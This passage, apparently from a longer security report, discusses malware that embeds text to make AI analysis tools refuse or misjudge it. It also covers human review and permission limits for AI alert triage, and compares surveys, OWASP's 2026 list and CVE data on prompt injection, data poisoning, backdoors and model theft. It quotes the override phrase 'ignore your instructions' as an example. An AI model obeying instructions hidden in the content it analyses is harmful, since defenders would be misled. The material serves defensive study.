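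Conventional analysis can test such a story without judging how convincing it is. A program presented as a well-known company's should have that company's digital signature, and running a program on an isolated machine shows what it does, regardless of the text it contains. Choi and colleagues say their attack isn't intended to defeat either check. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), ESET's Juraj Janosik says some conventional layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

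But conventional products miss malware too. SentinelLABS' Mac sample went undetected on VirusTotal for a month. Windows Defender also missed 10 of 39 programs it had previously detected once the cover story was added, apparently because the added material changed the structure of the files. Hidden text makes a model's clean verdict weak evidence on its own, but it doesn't make AI analysis useless. A model's warnings are more trustworthy, since malware authors rarely want their files to look more dangerous.

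### Permissions, human review and speed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises giving an assistant no more permissions than the author of the text it reads. By that rule, a tool that reads malware should have none. It can run on an isolated machine with no passwords or internet access and send its report to a separate system. This is less convenient for the analyst, because the tool can't look anything up online or test a stolen key, but the analysis needn't be much slower.

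Human review costs more time. A team could let the model raise an alert's priority by itself but close the alert only if a conventional detector also finds nothing wrong. Suppose the team gets 2,000 alerts a day and a person needs five minutes for each:

| Who can close an alert | Alerts people review | Hours a day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a person | 2,000 | 167 | 21 |
| The model, if a detector agrees | 600 | 50 | 6 |
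| The model alone | 400 | 33 | 4 |

The figures assume that the model marks 1,600 alerts for closing and that the detector disagrees on 200 of them. Requiring agreement then takes two more people than trusting the model but 15 fewer than reviewing everything. The team could also recheck a random 10% of the closed alerts. This would catch a single wrongly closed alert only 10% of the time, but if an intrusion caused 20 of them, the team would have an 88% chance of rechecking at least one. But the recheck might come hours later, after the attacker has taken the data.

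How long a security team can wait for human review depends on the work. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security, a company that fights online fraud, said that a person on her team reviews every conclusion before it goes out. A threat report can usually wait for that review, but ransomware can encrypt a computer in minutes. A team might therefore let the model disconnect a laptop from the network, which is easy to reverse, but require a person's approval to delete files or mark a program as safe. The team would also need a list of machines that the model can't disconnect, or an attacker could trick the model into disconnecting a hospital's main server.

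According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), ESET advises companies to treat a missing answer from an AI model as a reason for further checks and never to let a single model decide whether code is safe. This policy would defeat UAC-0099's comment, since a refusal would send the script to another tool or a person. But it also gives attackers an easy way to waste defenders' time by sending thousands of files that make the model refuse. A team can limit this by running refused files on an isolated machine first, so that people review only those that behave suspiciously.

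## How security teams rank these threats

Few security teams have enough staff to prepare equally for every attack on machine learning, so they have to choose which to prioritise. In recent surveys, these teams mostly put leaks of private data first and rank poisoning and model theft far lower. Experts who specialise in language models put prompt injection first. Public records of incidents and software flaws don't match either ranking well, partly because the records leave out some kinds of attack.

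### Early evidence from 2020 and 2024

An early study, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, came from a group at Microsoft. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, went through a list of eleven attacks with them, and asked which one would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing, four model inversion, four backdoors, three membership inference and two evasion. (That makes 29 answers, although each organisation could give only one, so at least one count seems to be wrong.)

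The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the interviews took place more than two years before ChatGPT. Kumar and colleagues thought poisoning might have come first because people remembered Tay, Microsoft's racist chatbot. One financial company mentioned Tay as the kind of attack it feared. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and one security analyst said the field "looks futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. No organisation chose attacks through the supply chain or software dependencies, which is how criminals reached Mercor six years later.

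The list also included only attacks on machine learning, so a respondent who worried most about an employee emailing a customer database to the wrong person couldn't choose that. The study therefore can't show that poisoning worried companies more than ordinary leaks did.

In 2024, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, surveyed 500 security professionals. According to Security Boulevard's *Security Professionals Cite AI as Top Security Risk*, their biggest concerns were leaked training data (35%), unauthorised use of AI within their organisations (33%) and outsiders hacking AI models (32%). With 500 respondents, differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the survey is better evidence that the three problems worried people about equally than that leaks came first. The shares add up to exactly 100%, so respondents may have had only three answers to choose from.

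### Four surveys from 2024 to 2026

The table below compares four more recent surveys. The figures for three of them come from the sponsors' own reports: the World Economic Forum's outlook for 2026, Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) and Microsoft's *Accelerate AI transformation with strong security*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance, ran the other survey with Google Cloud. The figures for that survey come from a summary in Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025).

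| Sponsor | Who answered | Date | Period covered | Answers allowed | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Chief executives, security chiefs and others | Published January 2026 | 2026 | Probably one | Data leaks through generative AI 34%, adversarial capabilities 29% (a year earlier, 22% and 47%) |
| Darktrace | More than 1,500 security professionals | 2026 | None given | Several | Exposure of sensitive data 61%, model integrity 34% |
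| Cloud Security Alliance and Google Cloud | 300 IT and security professionals | December 2025 | None given | Unclear | Data exposure 52%, model integrity 12%, poisoning 10% |
| Microsoft | Security and IT decision-makers at large companies developing generative AI applications | June and July 2024 | None given | Several | Data leaks 60%, poisoning 23%, adversarial prompts 22%, model theft 20% |

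Microsoft found that 95% of respondents thought their company needed security measures for its AI applications within 12 to 24 months, but it didn't ask them to rank the threats they expected over that period, which has now passed. Only the World Economic Forum tied its ranking to a particular year. The surveys are therefore evidence of what worried security teams when they answered, but only weak evidence of what the teams expected to happen over the following year or two.

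### Why the percentages can't be merged

A threat's percentage in a survey depends partly on how many answers respondents can choose. If 100 security managers all worry most about data leaks and second most about poisoning, a survey that allows one answer will show 100% for leaks and 0% for poisoning, while one that allows any number may show 100% for both. The eight percentages that Darktrace published add up to 332%, so respondents chose at least three answers on average. The fifteen in Microsoft's list add up to 469%. The World Economic Forum's two leading answers together took 63% of responses in 2026 and 69% the year before, which is consistent with respondents choosing only one. Averaging poisoning's 23% in Microsoft's survey with its 10% in the Cloud Security Alliance's would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning.

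The results also depend on how a sponsor groups the answers. Darktrace combined poisoning and adversarial attacks into "model integrity risks", which 34% of its respondents chose. Microsoft listed poisoning and adversarial prompts separately, at 23% and 22%. Between 23% and 45% of Microsoft's respondents chose at least one of them, depending on how many chose both. Darktrace's figure is near the middle of that range, so the two surveys don't show that concern about such attacks grew between 2024 and 2026. Microsoft also listed malicious models separately, which 32% chose, although such a model may be malicious because someone poisoned it.

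"Data leak" covers an even wider range of events. An employee may paste source code into a public chatbot, an assistant may show staff a file they shouldn't see, or a criminal may steal data on purpose. Microsoft combined accidental leaks and deliberate theft in one answer, so the 60% who chose it may have included very few people worried about training-data extraction. The answers also mixed causes with consequences. EchoLeak was a prompt injection that exposed private data, so a respondent worried about a similar attack could reasonably have ticked "adversarial prompt attacks", "data leak", or both.

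In the World Economic Forum's survey, "adversarial capabilities" means attackers' own use of AI, although researchers use "adversarial" for attacks on machine learning. Over a year, this answer fell by 18 percentage points while data leaks rose by 12. If each respondent had only one choice, growing concern about leaks could have caused some of that fall, even if people were just as afraid of attackers who use AI.

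The word "concerned" can cover very different levels of worry. Darktrace reports that 92% of respondents are concerned about the effect of AI agents on security, but only 45% are extremely or very concerned. It also reports that 44% are extremely or very concerned about third-party language models such as ChatGPT, yet its figures for five industries, described the same way, range from 71% to 87%. The industry figures probably include people who are only moderately concerned, since adding them would raise the overall figure from 44% to 76%.

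Microsoft, Darktrace and Google Cloud all sell security products, so they benefit when companies are concerned about security. Their figures may still be accurate, but a survey's sponsor chooses the questions and the possible answers. Microsoft's report says that 72% of respondents plan to buy a new product dedicated to AI security, and it ends by recommending a "comprehensive security solution". Vendors may also give more attention to problems they can sell products for. Companies already know how to sell tools that stop documents leaving a network, but it's much harder to sell a tool that reliably finds a backdoor in somebody else's model.

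Data exposure ranks well above poisoning or model integrity in all three surveys that included both, although the three used different samples and categories. Data exposure got 1.8 times as many answers as model integrity in Darktrace's survey, 2.6 times as many as poisoning in Microsoft's, and 5.2 times as many as poisoning in the Cloud Security Alliance's. The order among the less popular answers is much less reliable. If Microsoft's figures for developers come from the 204 respondents who were building or planning to build applications, each has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so its 23% for poisoning, 22% for adversarial prompts and 20% for model theft are effectively tied.

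### The experts' list

OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications is the best-known expert ranking. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which maintains the list, says hundreds of AI security experts contributed to the latest edition, published in August 2026. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that it keeps the ten categories of 2025 but changes the order of eight. The current order, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, is as follows:

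| 2026 | Risk | Meaning | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model act against the developer's intentions | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private or confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Outside models, data or software contain a flaw or an attack | 3 |
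| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, disrupts the service or allows copying | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People or software rely on a wrong answer | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users can read instructions or data meant only for the model | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The database from which the model retrieves documents has flaws | 8 |
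| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

OWASP's definition of prompt injection includes jailbreaks because it also covers input from the application's own user. Its list doesn't cover models that only classify things, so it has no entry for the methods that fooled Cylance's antivirus product.

Until 2026, OWASP based the ranking entirely on expert judgement. This time it also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Classifiers read the records and found enough detail in 6,639 of them to assign a category. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, reports that the experts' vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incident data for one quarter:

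$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times \text{vote} + 0.25 \times \text{incidents}$$

If, for illustration, both parts run from 0 to 10, a risk with a vote of 10 and no incidents scores 7.5. A risk with the maximum incident score would need a vote above 6.7 to overtake it. The project's leaders chose this weighting because they regard the list as a consensus and didn't want one unusual year of data to override it. Incident data can therefore move a risk up or down somewhat, but the 2026 list is mainly a survey of experts.

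The experts and the surveyed teams agree that data disclosure is a serious problem, but they differ on prompt injection. Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's list, while adversarial prompts got only 22% in Microsoft's survey. The dates probably explain some of the gap, because in 2024 fewer companies had given models access to email, files and payments. The groups also have different jobs. OWASP's contributors focus on how language-model applications fail, whereas an IT manager also has to worry about staff, regulations and everything else on the network.

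The rise of excessive agency from sixth place to third reflects the spread of agents. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, is sceptical of this ranking and told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs a good deal of freedom to find and repair its own security flaws. That justifies giving an agent permissions for a specific repair job, but not letting it read employees' mail or make payments, which is the kind of unnecessary access the category describes.

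The list also involves commercial interests. The OWASP GenAI Security Project takes sponsorship from companies that sell AI security products, and its co-founder Steve Wilson is an executive at one, Exabeam. But the list has hundreds of contributors, so any single company should have less influence over it than a sponsor has over its own survey.

### What public incident records show

Prompt injection wouldn't have made OWASP's top ten based on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Misinformation, by contrast, had many incidents but a low rank from the experts. The expert vote and the incident data agreed closely on disclosure of sensitive information.

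OWASP's explanation is plausible, but a low count can't confirm it. The count would also be low if few attackers used prompt injection, if victims didn't notice it, or if investigators recorded it under its result, such as a data leak. Advocates of any rare threat could make the same argument, so OWASP's explanation needs other evidence, such as the number of attempts that companies block.

In a Darktrace survey, 32% of organisations reported a prompt injection attack, and nearly 62% reported an attack using deepfaked audio or video. The prompt injection figure supports OWASP's view that public databases miss many attempts. But it doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded, and respondents might have counted anything from a stolen mailbox to a customer typing "ignore your instructions" into a support chatbot.

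Software vulnerabilities are easier to count than attacks, because researchers and vendors register them in the CVE catalogue, the international list that includes EchoLeak. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, identified 6,086 AI-related entries from 2018 to 2025. The researchers found candidates by keyword and checked them with a language model. AI-related entries rose 34.6%, from 1,583 in 2024 to 2,130 in 2025, while new entries overall rose 17.9%. The AI-related share of new entries reached 4.42% in 2025.

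These numbers have little to do with poisoning or model theft. Just over half of the entries, 3,127, concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, including Nvidia's drivers. Girnus and colleagues had information about the underlying flaw for only 664 entries. The most common type among those was cross-site scripting (62 entries), a long-familiar flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, followed by code injection (45) and flaws that can let a malicious file run code when a program opens it (38). The last type matters for the AI supply chain because a downloaded model can be a malicious file.

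The number of entries in the catalogue also depends on where people look for flaws. AI-related entries rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because Google audited TensorFlow, its machine-learning software. Girnus and colleagues call that increase artificial. They regard the growth since 2024 as real because it extends across many products, though greater interest from researchers may also have contributed. They forecast 2,800 to 3,600 new entries for 2026, a prediction that anyone can check, unlike the surveys' rankings.

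Of the 3,257 entries with a severity score, 1,593 (about half) are high or critical. Another passage in the report gives the share as 26.2%, but that is out of all 6,086 entries, nearly half of which have no score. Severity is also highest in some of the smaller categories. Of the 114 supply-chain entries, 46.5% are high or critical, compared with 18% for hardware, so the largest category doesn't necessarily deserve attention first.

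A catalogue of software flaws can't say much about some of the attacks in the surveys. A distillation campaign may use an API exactly as its developer designed it, and a poisoned web page isn't a bug in any particular program. The following table compares several concerns from Microsoft's survey with OWASP's ranking and the public evidence:

| Threat | Microsoft's survey, 2024 | OWASP, 2026 | Public evidence |
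|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 60% | 2 | Incident data close to the experts' vote |
| Wrong or misleading answers | 36% | 7 | Among the most frequent incidents |
| Poisoning | 23% | 5 | Strong experiments, but few confirmed attacks on large models |
| Prompt injection | 22% | 1 | Outside the top ten on incidents alone, though many companies report attempts |
| Model theft | 20% | No separate entry | Large alleged distillation campaigns against a few AI companies |

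OWASP stopped listing model theft separately in its 2025 edition, so the ranking gives little idea of how serious the experts consider that threat. OWASP now treats copying a model through its API as one form of unbounded consumption. That category rose to sixth place, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs of dealing with it, not to an increase in theft.

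### Whether research assumes too much access

A threat may also rank low because published attacks need access that real attackers rarely have. Grosse and colleagues tested this with their 2023 survey of AI practitioners. They compared the assumptions behind six kinds of attack with the access that respondents said they gave to outsiders. All six were possible against some systems, but the proportions varied widely:

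| Attack | Access that the attacker needs | Respondents whose systems allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
| Model extraction | Submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Evasion without the weights | Submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Inferring general properties of the training data | See the weights | 4.8% |
| Backdoor through the final dataset | Change training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
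| Evasion with the weights | Submit inputs and see the weights | 4.1% |

These are shares of systems that an attacker could approach, whether or not the attack would succeed. For instance, an outsider might be able to send inputs, but too few to copy the model.

For poisoning, research and practice differed most in the quantity of data. Of 32 papers on backdoors in an earlier review, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the training data, and most papers on other kinds of poisoning assumed the same. Fewer than 11% of respondents took 10 to 30% of their training data from public sources, and they tended to use either very little public data or a great deal. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often overestimated what attackers could do and should study attacks that alter less than 10% of the data.

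Researchers have since done that, and the results are less comforting for defenders. In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, though they made up far less than 1% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues' criticism of the older papers was fair, but it no longer shows that poisoning is impractical. Their survey also suggests that many companies could be attacked through a supplier, since 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties.

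People who knew more about AI security didn't report stricter access controls than those who knew less. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or the type of application may determine how much access outsiders get. If so, a security team may understand a threat well and still have little influence over how exposed the company is to it.

The survey is a limited guide to today's risks. Respondents described their own systems, and most worked in Europe or North America. Attackers may also find ways into a system that its operators don't know about, so actual exposure could be higher than reported.

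### Whether teams underrate poisoning and model theft

According to Tenable, the Cloud Security Alliance argues in its report that organisations' priorities are misplaced because they concentrate on data exposure and often overlook threats specific to AI. Security teams may rank those threats low because they know little about them. The interview study *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an earlier study of 72 participants by Franziska Boenisch and colleagues, who concluded that machine-learning practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats and treated security as secondary to functionality.

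Teams also learn from incidents they notice, and backdoors and copied models are much harder to notice than customer records that appear online. A team that ranks threats by past experience will therefore tend to underrate both. But a lack of reports could also mean that these attacks are rare.

Frequency isn't the only thing that matters, either. Suppose a company has a 20% chance each year of an ordinary data leak that costs $500,000, and a 0.5% chance of a backdoor attack that costs $20 million. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the cost:

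$$0.20 \times \$500{,}000 = 0.005 \times \$20{,}000{,}000 = \$100{,}000$$

The company should expect the same average loss from both, although the leak is 40 times as likely. If its staff rank threats by how often they happen, they will put the backdoor far too low. But nobody has a reliable estimate of the backdoor's probability. If it were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the expected loss from the backdoor would be only $10,000 a year, and the staff would be right to put the leak first.

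Teams have good reasons to rank data exposure first. It doesn't require a skilled attacker, it can happen in any company whose employees use a chatbot, and it can break privacy law even if nobody misuses the data. The usual measures against it, such as limiting what each person and program can read, also reduce the damage from prompt injection, so they are a sensible first purchase for a team with a small budget. Darktrace found that 60% of organisations had controls based on users' identities or roles, 54% had tools to prevent data loss, and 34% filtered prompts or applied similar controls to inputs and outputs.

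The right ranking also depends on what a company does with AI. A law firm that pays for Copilot has no model of its own to steal, so it can reasonably rank model theft near the bottom. Anthropic's models are among its most valuable assets, and it says that distillers have sent it well over a hundred million requests. A bank that trains its own fraud detector is somewhere in between, because criminals could use a copy of the detector to prepare transactions that it would miss. Surveys that combine such companies in one percentage will show model theft as a minor concern even if it is the main worry for the few with the most to lose.

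Poisoning is harder to dismiss in this way, because a company can suffer from a poisoned model without having trained it. The law firm can't inspect the web pages used to train Copilot's underlying model, and it can't retrain the model. It can limit what the assistant can do and ask the supplier how it checks its data. Some of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020 already expected their suppliers to handle such problems. That is reasonable if suppliers rank poisoning much higher than their customers do, but none of these surveys reports suppliers' answers separately.
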